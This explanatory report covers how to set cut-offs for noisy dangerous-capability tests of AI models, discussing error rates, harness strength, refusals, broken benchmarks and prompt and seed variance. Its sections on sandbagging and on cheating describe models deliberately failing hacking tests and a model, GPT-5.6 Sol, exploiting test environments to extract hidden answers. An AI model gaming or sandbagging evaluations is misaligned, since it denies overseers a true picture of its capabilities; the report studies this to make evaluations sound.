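# Setting decision thresholds for noisy dangerous-capability tests of AI models

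## What a capability test decides and how it can be wrong

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help cause severe harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. The companies that build the most advanced models, called frontier models, run these tests before release, and government institutes and independent testers run their own. The results influence whether the company releases the model, who can use it, and how closely the company guards the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it.

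*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind tests for dangerous capabilities. Researchers choose a set of tasks that represents what a malicious user would need from the model, then try to get the model to score highly on it. They usually hope for a low score, because they can then argue that the model lacks the ability and needs no special safeguards.

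That argument depends on the score being accurate. A test can flag a model that lacks the dangerous ability, which is a false alarm, or clear a model that has it, which is a miss. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025), written by practitioners who build such tests at the firm Pattern Labs, describes the harm from each error. After a miss, people make high-stakes decisions without knowing about the danger. An overly strict test holds back a useful model, and it may also teach people to distrust the test and ignore its warnings about real dangers.

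### From an attempt to a decision

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) divides a capability test into the task, the prompt that presents it, the operating conditions (tools, computing budget and settings), the criteria for a good answer, and the metric that turns answers into a number. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes these parts in enough detail to follow a single result from start to finish.

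The tasks were hacking challenges in which the model had to find a hidden piece of text using skills a real attacker needs, such as reconnaissance or building an exploit for a known vulnerability. Google and an outside firm had written 50 challenges, and Google focused on the 12 hardest, which it set at the level of an experienced professional. The model worked inside a program that prompted it to plan and let it run commands and Python scripts and search the web.

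Google gave the model between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted the challenge as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. Under this rule, the same model can earn quite different scores depending on how many attempts it gets. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a challenge on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the challenge will count as solved about 10% of the time with 10 attempts and about 87% of the time with 200.

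Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. It solved two of the 11 by finding a shortcut that the designers had not intended. Google's experts read the transcripts, judged that the model could probably have solved both in the intended way, and counted them. The score of 11 put the model over what Google calls an alert threshold.

Cybersecurity experts then reviewed these results along with those from a newer set of 13 challenges, each simulating an attack from beginning to end. Gemini 3 Pro had completed none of the 13. Google concluded that the model had not reached the level of ability its safety framework treats as critical. It released the model and kept its cyber safeguards in place as a precaution. The score of 11 out of 12 alone leaves out the rule about attempts, the ruling on shortcuts, and the conflicting result of the second test.

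### Three things called "the threshold"

People say that a model is "over the threshold" and may mean any of three things, which sit on different scales.

The *capability threshold* is a level of real ability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve developers' policies by a nonprofit that tests AI models, describes it as the point where a capability would pose severe risk and require new safeguards. It need not mention a test score. Google's threshold for cyberattacks is roughly the ability to help attackers enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. Gekker and colleagues give a more concrete example for an imagined regulator worried about insiders at places like power plants. Their threshold is a model that can, 10% of the time, write code that spreads through a network and does damage. They want experts to settle such definitions while designing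 the test, because a dispute over what counts as dangerous is much worse once the results are in. By that standard, a threshold based on expected harm is hard to apply, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis.

In what follows, a *capable model* is one whose real ability lies above the capability threshold, whatever it scored.

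The evaluator raises a flag if a model's test score is at or above the *cut-off* and gives a clear result if it is below. Shah and colleagues describe mapping capability thresholds to a measurable score, and someone has to choose that mapping. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, likewise treats specifying the threshold and determining whether a model has met it as separate tasks. An evaluator can move the cut-off without changing the capability threshold. Raising the cut-off produces fewer false alarms but more misses. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) describes the same trade-off for systems that pick suspects out of a population, where stricter criteria miss more true targets.

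Google deliberately sets its alert threshold low, to flag a model that may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. A flag on a model still short of that level therefore results partly from warning early. This report still counts it as a false alarm, provided the experts' verdict was right. If the experts find that the model's abilities are still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the response under Google's framework may include moving the alert threshold.

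The *action probability* is the probability that a model is capable above which safeguards are justified. It equals 1/(1 + L), where L, the loss ratio, is the loss from missing a capable model divided by the loss from a false alarm. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, safeguards are justified for any model with more than a 10% chance of being capable. Two people can therefore interpret the evidence the same way and still disagree about what to do, because they weigh the two errors differently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes the same point about choosing which AI companies to audit, where some stakeholders would rather tolerate needless audits and others would rather tolerate dangerous companies escaping scrutiny.

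Gemini 3 Pro was over the cut-off, but Google judged it to be under the capability threshold. Google kept the safeguards anyway, which makes sense if it thought the chance of being wrong was high enough to act on. When Google cannot rule out that a model has reached a critical level, its procedure is to label the model that way and apply safeguards. It initially gave this label to an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, until further analysis persuaded it that the model fell short of the level. Google still uses the label. According to the commentator thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google's safety summary for that newer frontier model says it cannot rule out that the model has reached various thresholds.

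### One thousand models

The terms for a test's mistakes come from medicine and statistics, and they are easiest to learn from an invented example with whole numbers. Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 models, of which 200 are capable. The test correctly classifies 90% of the capable models and 90% of the others.

| | Test flags | Test clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable | 180 | 20 (misses) | 200 |
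| Not capable | 80 (false alarms) | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is the probability, before the test, that a model of this kind is capable, which here is 200 out of 1,000, or 20%. *Sensitivity* is the share of capable models that the test flags, here 180 out of 200, or 90%. *Specificity* is the share of non-capable models that the test clears, here 720 out of 800, also 90%.

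A decision-maker looking at a flagged model wants something else, namely the probability that this model is capable. That is the *predictive value* of the flag. Of the 260 flagged models 180 are capable, so it is 69%. Sensitivity starts from the capable models and asks how many get a flag; predictive value starts from the flags and asks how many belong to capable models. Reading the one as the other is a common mistake, and here it would make a flag look a good deal more certain than it is. In general, writing π for the base rate,

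$$\text{predictive value} = \frac{\pi \times \text{sensitivity}}{\pi \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\pi)\times(1-\text{specificity})}.$$

With the numbers above, this is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or about 0.69. The result depends on the base rate, so a positive result from the same test is less likely to be correct where capable models are rarer. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) traces this problem from medical screening to predictions of violent crime.

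The *likelihood ratio* of a test result is the probability that a capable model gets that result divided by the probability that a model that isn't capable gets it. The test flags 90% of capable models and 10% of the others, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 9. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. Before the test, the odds that a model is capable are 200 to 800, or 1 to 4. After a flag they are 9 to 4, a probability of 69%, as before. A clear result has a likelihood ratio of one ninth and lowers the odds to 1 to 36, a probability of 2.7%. This matches the 20 misses among the 740 cleared models.

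The test can change a decision only if the action probability lies between these two values, 2.7% and 69%, which means a miss is between 0.44 and 36 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the action probability is about 1%, and a clear result still leaves the model above it. The right policy would then be to put safeguards on every model, whatever its test result. A ratio that high is plausible for harms on the scale that safety frameworks address.

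Real tests do not come with a table like this one, and their error rates are mostly unknown. To fill in the table, an evaluator needs *reference models*, whose ability is known by other means. The rate of misses is especially hard to estimate. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that success at a task proves a model can do it, but failure proves little, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have brought out the model's best performance. Using prompting, tools, computing budget or extra training to bring out that performance is called *elicitation*.

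GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one common type on the benchmark CyberSecEval 2. Researchers on another project, Naptime, gave the same model better tools, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it had several. A 50% cut-off would have cleared the model in the first test and flagged it in the second, though the model hadn't changed. Nobody could have told from the 5% score alone how much it understated the model's capability.

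Barnett and Thiergart's asymmetry holds for the test task itself, since success proves that the model can do that task. But test tasks are stand-ins for real ones, as they acknowledge, so false alarms are still possible. A model can pass the test without being able to do the real task. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, solved eleven hard challenges but could not finish any of the thirteen simulated attacks.

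### Ability and tendency

A capability test measures what a model can do. Other safety tests measure what it tends to do, which researchers call its *propensity*. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) makes the same distinction. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that either can be present without the other. An obedient model may be dangerous because it does whatever a criminal asks, while an unruly one may be too weak to do much harm.

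Refusal tests measure propensity. xAI ran one for its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) to measure the model's willingness to assist with serious crimes, from hacking to making nuclear weapons. A model that refuses every such request may still be able to fulfil them. xAI's later *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) accordingly has a separate assessment of what the model could contribute to weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation.

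Google's work on manipulation shows that a model's tendency to manipulate can increase without a measured increase in its ability to do so. In simulated conversations, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google also ran a study with 610 people, some of whom talked to a chatbot while the rest read flashcards, and measured whether they changed their opinions, donated or signed petitions. It found no statistically significant difference between the two models in that study, which it relied on most to judge whether Gemini 3 Pro was near the critical level.

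The two also call for different mathematics. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from the standard model of ability testing, in which the probability of solving a task is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}},$$

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b the difficulty of the task and a how sharply success depends on the gap between them. At θ = b the chance is one half. More ability never hurts, and a single cut-off on the score makes sense. For a propensity such as risk aversion they multiply two such curves, one rising and one falling, because a model can fail a task through too much caution as well as too little.

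The difference between capability and propensity tests matters when reading research on noisy tests, because much of it concerns refusals or behaviour. If a model refuses under one wording of a request and complies under another, that mixture may be the correct result for a propensity test, but in a capability test it more likely means that one wording failed to bring out an ability the model has. Refusals can also lower capability scores, because a model that declines a task gets the same zero as a model that cannot do it. Evaluators can reduce this problem by testing a version of the model without safety training, an advantage that Barnett and Thiergart note outside attackers may lack. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues warn that propensity scores, in turn, often mix tendency with ability or with refusal.

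A *nuisance condition* is a feature of the test setup that can change the score without changing the model's ability, such as the prompt format, the random seed or the temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's output is). Gekker and colleagues give code style and irrelevant text as other examples. Google shuffled the answer options in its multiple-choice biology and chemistry questions and asked each question repeatedly to limit the effect of answer position and chance on the result.

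An evaluator who has a test score must decide where to set the cut-off, given the consequences of each kind of mistake. They must also estimate how likely a flagged model is to have the dangerous capability, and decide whether to trust a flag more if it persists when the test's format or random seed changes.

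## Causes of false alarms and missed capabilities

A score can be wrong by chance. A model that solves a task half the time will sometimes fail it three times in a row, and more attempts will correct the score. Other errors push every attempt in the same direction, so the average stays wrong no matter how many attempts the model makes.

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, put the difference into an equation. The classical theory of testing people treats a score φ as the sum of a true score θ and a random error ε that averages out to zero. Jo and Wilson argue that AI models need more terms:

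$$\phi = \theta + s(x) + r(h) + g(c) + \dots + \epsilon.$$

Here s(x) is the shift due to the wording and layout of a question, r(h) is the shift due to settings such as temperature, and g(c) is the shift due to context such as the system prompt. Running more trials reduces only ε.

More attempts can make a test more likely to miss a capability if the setup is poor. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the tasks on a test with a cut-off of 50%, but a poor setup lowers its success rate to 45%. With 100 attempts, the model has about an 18% chance of reaching the cut-off by luck. With 1,000 attempts, the chance is below 0.1%.

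Prompt wording and sampling settings can raise or lower a score. Many other systematic errors shift scores in a predictable direction, so an evaluator who finds one knows whether to suspect a missed capability or a false alarm.

### Weak elicitation and the harness

Evaluators call the software around a model its *harness*. It passes the task to the model, carries out the model's actions and controls how much the model can see of its own earlier work. A weak harness lowers the model's score, which causes evaluators to miss capabilities.

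The choice of harness can change a model's score substantially, as it did on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. The games don't test dangerous capabilities. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses in September 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% in the Standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it saves, and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

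ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort. Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% in the Standard harness and between 96.7% and 99.9% in the other, so an 80% cut-off would have flagged it at every level in the second harness and at none in the Standard one. The higher score also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000. Spending more on the Standard harness would have made its estimate more precise, but the estimate would still have been too low.

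OpenAI had already worked out why the harness mattered so much, using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in high scores for its own models, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support the same conclusion.

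ARC Prize has good reason to keep the Standard harness, since it tests every developer's models under the same conditions. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness.

Evaluators test for dangerous capabilities to learn what an attacker could get out of a model, and an attacker has no reason to choose a weaker harness. Evaluators should therefore use the strongest harness available. Even then, the score is only a lower bound, because someone may later build a better harness.

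### Refusals and sandbagging

If a model would solve a share p of the tasks but refuses a share r of them, regardless of difficulty, its score is p(1 − r). A model that could solve 70% and refuses 40% scores 42%, and rerunning the test gives about the same score. Google's rule of counting a challenge as solved after one success in many attempts would help only on tasks that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes accepts.

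An attacker who gets past the refusals can use the 70% model. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) therefore recommend in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that developers test a model both with and without its safeguards. They found that Google had published dangerous-capability results only for the safeguarded Gemini 1.5, while letting customers fine-tune two versions on any data, which made the safeguards easy to remove.

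Removing refusals for a test is difficult. Meta reported cybersecurity tests of models "without guardrails", but Bowen and colleagues point out that those models still refused requests. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its Claude models but did not report its refusal rate. Some developers train a model to refuse alongside the rest of its training, so they have no earlier version without refusals and must build one for the test. When Bowen and colleagues surveyed them, outside testers mostly had access only to safeguarded models. That has changed in at least one case, as METR (2026) received both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" one.

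A model may also fail on purpose, which is called sandbagging. Barnett and Thiergart describe a model that recognises a hacking test and deliberately does badly, so the developer protects it too lightly. Repeating the test does not help, because the model has the same reason to fail each time. Further training on the task might force the model to show what it can do, but this requires examples of success, and there are none for a kind of attack that no human has discovered. Researchers have tested ways to detect sandbagging, but detectors also make errors. METR did not report sandbagging by Sol, but it did see the model reasoning about the evaluation environment, which a sandbagging model would need to be able to do.

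Sandbagging is more troublesome than a weak harness in one respect. A weak harness can lower any model's score, but only a model that has a dangerous capability can hide it, so the error from sandbagging falls on exactly the models the test is meant to catch.

### Faulty tasks and leaked answers

The people who write tests also make mistakes. In SWE-bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark, a model must add a feature to an existing program, and hidden tests then check the result. In July 2026 OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken.

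An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each one by running its tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final judgment. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five software engineers examined each suspicious task and found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the tasks the filter didn't flag, so the true number could be higher.

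Most kinds of fault that OpenAI found lower the score. Some hidden tests require an implementation detail that the instructions never mention, so they reject programs that work. Some instructions omit a requirement or point the model towards the wrong behaviour. Other faults can raise the score, because the tests check too little and pass incomplete solutions. The engineers judged this to be the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents that reviewed it put the figure at only 4.1%.

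The best models had reached 80.3% on these tasks. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a model with that score must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 10% of the benchmark. The tests probably accepted incomplete work in some of those cases. In others, the model may have guessed the unstated requirement or seen the original solution during training. You can't tell from the total score whether repairing the benchmark would raise or lower a given model's result. Running the benchmark more often wouldn't help, because a test that rejects a correct program will reject it every time.

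OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro only that February, as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark with similar flaws. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) called the older benchmark "increasingly contaminated", meaning that its problems or solutions had appeared in models' training data. OpenAI also examined 27.6% of its tasks, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of these, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct answers. A model could therefore solve every problem correctly and still score 84% or less. The best models already scored 80.9%, so their remaining failures were weak evidence that they lacked any ability.

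Contamination raises scores and causes false alarms. OpenAI compares it to showing students the exam questions and answers in advance. The model repeats a remembered answer on every attempt, so rerunning the test doesn't correct the score. The evaluator needs new or private tasks.

Contamination and overly strict tests can also combine to rank models in the wrong order. If a hidden test requires a function name that the instructions never give, a competent model that has never seen the problem will fail, while a weaker one that has seen the published solution may pass.

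Coding benchmarks are public, so outsiders can find these faults. Developers tend to keep their dangerous-capability tasks secret, for good reasons, which makes it much harder for outsiders to audit them.

### Cheating, and the three scores of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of software task at which the model succeeds 50% of the time. It measures a task's length by how long the task takes a skilled human. In June 2026, METR published its attempt to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol.

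Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. On one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

METR calculated the time horizon under three ways of scoring these attempts. The last column of the table applies a hypothetical safety rule that flags any model with a time horizon of 24 hours or more.

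| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Result at a 24-hour cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Clear |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Flag |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | Flag |

The model and its attempts are the same in every row, so only the scoring rule determines whether Sol is flagged. Both intervals that METR gives include 24 hours, so an evaluator who had chosen either of those rules still couldn't be confident of the result. More trials would narrow the intervals but wouldn't resolve the disagreement between the rules.

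Each rule contains a guess about what Sol would have done if it had worked honestly. Counting cheating as failure assumes that it couldn't have solved the task, which produces a miss if it could. Google made the opposite judgment about Gemini 3 Pro's two shortcuts. Counting every exploit as a success, on the other hand, credits the model with software skills it may not have. (On a hacking test the case for counting it is better, since finding a hole in the test environment is itself a kind of hacking.)

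Discarding the cheating attempts is neutral only if Sol cheated as often on tasks it could do as on tasks it couldn't. If it cheated mainly when it was stuck, discarding those attempts removes failures and inflates the time horizon. Discarding them also left METR with no data on several long tasks, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes as among the most informative. Such tasks matter because, as Lee (2026) explains in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, METR can put an upper limit on a model's ability only if the model fails some tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model from Anthropic, had solved some of the hardest tasks, and the interval for its time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours.

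METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol fell short of OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement, but it based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, which developed Sol. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

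### Tasks easier than the real activity

A model can score high on a test without cheating and still lack the capability the test is meant to measure. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real work. A computer can score all of METR's tasks, none of them involves other agents, and few require the model to economise on a scarce resource. Lee adds that in real work it may be unclear what needs doing, and people may disagree about whether someone did it well.

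Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts based on such benchmarks with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He finds that the tasks models can complete in real research are far shorter than the forecasts imply. Staff choose which work to give the models, which may skew the comparison, but it suggests that a one-day time horizon on METR's tasks may correspond to a much shorter one in a real laboratory.

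METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). More runs of the older coding tasks could not have revealed that weakness.

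The gap between tests and reality is even wider in biology. An essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence describes a series of increasingly realistic tests. The UK AI Safety Institute had experts write questions whose answers are hard to find online, and models did as well as PhD students who had an hour per question and could look up anything. But knowing facts is easier than getting an experiment to work, so the research organisation Future House asked models to diagnose what had gone wrong in laboratory procedures. The models did much worse than PhD researchers. Even a model that passed this test might be of little use to a novice, and only a laboratory trial with people can show whether it helps.

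According to the essay, a model that fails one of these tests is probably safe, while a model that passes may or may not be dangerous. This reasoning is sound if nearly every capable model would pass. Suppose 20% of models are capable, and 95% of those pass an easy test, as do 60% of the rest. A failure then lowers the probability that a model is capable from 20% to 3%, while a pass raises it only to 28% because so many of the rest also pass.

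Barnett and Thiergart warn that a model's failure on a test proves little about its ability at the test task. The essay is about the next inference, from ability at the test task to ability at the real task. An evaluator who wants to clear a model because it failed an easy test has to justify both inferences.

A failure is less reassuring if elicitation is weak. Suppose a poor harness turns 40% of would-be passes into failures, so that the pass rate falls to 57% for capable models and 36% for the others. A pass still means a 28% chance that the model is capable, but a failure now lowers the probability only to 14%. If sandbagging causes the same loss among capable models alone, the pass rates are 57% for capable models and 60% for the others, and a model that fails has a 21% chance of being capable, slightly higher than before the test.

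Barnett and Thiergart see no guarantee that an easier "precursor" ability will appear before the dangerous one and give warning of it, as developers often assume, because a single improvement in training or elicitation could produce both at once. A model might also learn a missing skill from material in its prompt, or an attacker might find a route to the same harm that doesn't need the skill.

Future House's result shows how hard it is to rule out weak elicitation in practice. It is the reassuring result in the series, because a failure like this would let a company release its model. But the human experts in the study could use tools and the models could not, and Planned Obsolescence acknowledges in a footnote that models with web search might do a lot better.

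## How prompt format, sampling and grading move the score

Changing the prompt format, the random seed or the wording of the grader's instructions can raise or lower a score. A model that scores 52% on a test with a 50% cut-off might have scored 47% with another reasonable format, and an evaluator who ran only one format wouldn't know. How much this matters depends on the size of each effect and on whether a bigger test would shrink it.

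Researchers have measured these effects on both capability tests and propensity tests, which measure whether a model refuses requests or produces harmful output. A figure from one kind of test may not hold for the other.

### Splitting the variance

Suppose two models each score 50% on the same questions. One always gets the same half right, while the other has an even chance on every question. If the test is rerun, the consistent model will get the same score and the erratic model a slightly different one. With new questions, both scores may change.

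Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two sources of variation with a standard result, the law of total variance:

$$\operatorname{Var}_{x,\varepsilon}[A(x,\varepsilon)] = \operatorname{Var}_x\big[\operatorname{E}_\varepsilon[A]\big] + \operatorname{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}_\varepsilon[A]\big].$$

Here A(x, ε) is the model's score on question x, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and ε is the randomness in generating that answer. E is an average, Var is a variance, and the subscript shows what varies. The first term on the right, which Wang calls the data variance, measures how much the model's average score differs between questions. The second term, which Wang calls the prediction variance, measures how much the scores of repeated answers to the same question differ, averaged over all questions. Both of the models above have a total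 variance of 0.25, which is all data variance for the consistent model and all prediction variance for the erratic one.

If the evaluator asks N questions and collects K answers to each, the variance of the final score is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\text{data variance} + \frac{\text{prediction variance}}{K}\right).$$

Adding questions reduces both the data variance and the prediction variance. Sampling more answers to the same questions reduces only the prediction variance, so it doesn't help with a model that answers consistently. The data variance matters because the tasks in a dangerous-capability test represent many others that an attacker might attempt. An evaluator could ignore it if the test questions were the only ones that mattered.

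Wang measured the noise from the choice of questions and the noise from repeated answers, called prediction noise, on capability tests, mostly in mathematics and programming, using more than 100,000 pairs of models. When two models answer the same questions, much of the variation in question difficulty cancels out, and prediction noise is usually the larger part. On the mathematics test MATH500, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half of that from repeated answers. The ratio was about a sixth for two versions of a model trained from the same starting point and tested on SWE-bench Verified. Collecting more answers per question therefore makes such comparisons much more precise.

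Averaging over repeated answers helps a danger test less than it helps a comparison between two models. When two models answer the same problems, much of the error from the choice of problems cancels. A danger test compares one model with a fixed cut-off, so that error remains. In Wang's figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, averaging reduced the standard error of a comparison from 4 points to between 1 and 2 when both models answered the same problems, but only from 6 points to 4 without that pairing.

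Formats and graders add further terms. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, extends the split to cover them, borrowing from a theory that psychologists developed for tests marked by human raters. Leaving out temperature and some finer interactions, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{I}}{N}+\frac{\sigma^2_{F}}{V}+\frac{\sigma^2_{G}}{M}+\frac{\sigma^2_{IF}}{NV}+\frac{\sigma^2_{IG}}{NM}+\frac{\sigma^2_{FG}}{VM}+\frac{\sigma^2_{R}}{NVMR}.$$

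N is the number of test items, V the number of prompt variants, M the number of graders, and R the number of fresh runs for each combination of item, variant and grader. Each σ² is the variance from one source, with I for items, F for format or wording, G for graders and R for runs. A pair of letters means an interaction, such as a format that helps on some items and hurts on others. The evaluator can shrink a term by increasing the counts in its denominator.

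| Source of variation | More items help | More runs help | More prompt variants help | More graders help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some items are harder than others | Yes | No | No | No |
| A format shifts the score on every item | No | No | Yes | No |
| A format suits some items better than others | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A grader is strict or lenient throughout | No | No | No | Yes |
| Graders disagree about particular items | Yes | No | No | Yes |
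| A wording affects one grader more than another | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Runs differ by chance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If formats shift the whole score with a standard deviation of 3 points, an evaluator who uses one format has a 3-point error from format whether the test has 100 items or 100,000. The usual confidence interval leaves this error out and narrows as items are added, so it becomes less trustworthy with more data. Messing showed this on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, a test of preference rather than capability or refusal. With 2,000 votes, the 95% intervals from one automated grader with one wording contained the average over all graders and wordings only 78% of the time.

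### Prompt format and capability scores

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the prompts of eight capability benchmarks without changing the meaning of the questions. The changes included typos, stray spaces, quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt, added personas or emotional phrases, and paraphrases written by a language model. A language model and human annotators checked a sample of the altered questions and found that 99.8% kept all the information needed to answer.

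The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, from the original prompt to the worst alteration of each type, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Typos and spacing | Characters around the prompt | Added personas or context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
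| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

These are worst cases, and a careful evaluator wouldn't fill a test with typos. Evaluators choose between clean phrasings and layouts, and Claude Opus 4.5 lost less than 2 points when these changed. But GPT-5 lost almost 6 points to paraphrasing, which barely affected the other three models, and Llama lost over 20 to extra characters around the prompt. A single alteration changed the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Since the same change affects models so differently, an evaluator can't measure a format's effect on one model and subtract it from another model's score. Letting Claude reason step by step before answering raised its accuracy but made it only slightly more stable, reducing the average drop from 2.8 points to 2.4.

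Romanou and colleagues also used the law of total variance, but varied the prompt instead of the random seed. They attributed roughly half of the variance in most open-weight models, and more than a quarter in the commercial ones, to the prompt changes. They ran each altered prompt only once, so some of that share is ordinary run-to-run noise, and they treat the figures as upper bounds.

The share of variance in individual answers that is due to format is a poor guide to how far the total score moves. For example, a model might score 50% on 500 questions, with half of the variance in its answers due to format. If each format flips answers independently from question to question, most of the flips cancel out, and the total score varies between formats with a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. The total moves much further if a format pushes the answers to many questions in the same direction,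 as extra characters did with Llama.

Messing tested three models on 200 questions from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, using four prompt variants, three temperatures and eight repetitions. The prompt variants accounted for only 2.7% of the variance in the average score, and accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% between them. Most of the variance came from differences between questions. These results are compatible with findings of larger prompt effects, because Messing analyzed the variance of the average, where flips in individual answers largely cancel, and used clean variants that all asked for the same form of answer.

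Messing also tried a fifth variant, which left out the instruction to answer with a letter. Models often wrote so much that their responses were cut off before they answered. Messing excluded this variant, but calculated that counting the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%. A single bad format can thus cause most of the variance in scores, so an evaluator should read the failed responses before averaging over formats.

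### Random seeds and temperature

Runs can differ even at a temperature of zero, where a model always chooses the most probable next piece of text. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) tested twelve combinations of model, harness and temperature on SWE-bench Verified, ten times each, and found that the share of tasks solved varied between runs at temperature zero. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) compared responses to harmful requests at temperature zero across five random seeds. Llama 3.1 8B gave the same response word for word with all five seeds for 73.4% of requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B for only 17.6%. Larsen's likely explanation is small rounding differences when graphics chips process requests in batches.

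Perfect repeatability wouldn't make the score more accurate, so ten matching runs at temperature zero are weak evidence that it is right. Suppose a model would solve a task on 60% of attempts at an ordinary temperature. At temperature zero it makes the same attempt every time, so the evaluator sees either 100% or 0%. The uncertainty remains, but it now comes from differences between tasks instead of differences between runs. Wang's measurements on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, fit this account. Prediction noise, which varies between runs, was the larger part at a temperature of 0.8, and data noise, which comes from the choice of tasks, was the larger part at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

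Temperature can also change the average capability score, and the direction depends on the model. *SWT-Bench* (2024) reports that, on a benchmark where models write tests for software bugs, GPT-4 tended to do worse and less consistently as the temperature rose from 0 to 0.7. In the newer runs on SWE-bench Verified, the effect varied significantly between models. An evaluator who wants a model's best performance has to try several temperatures with it.

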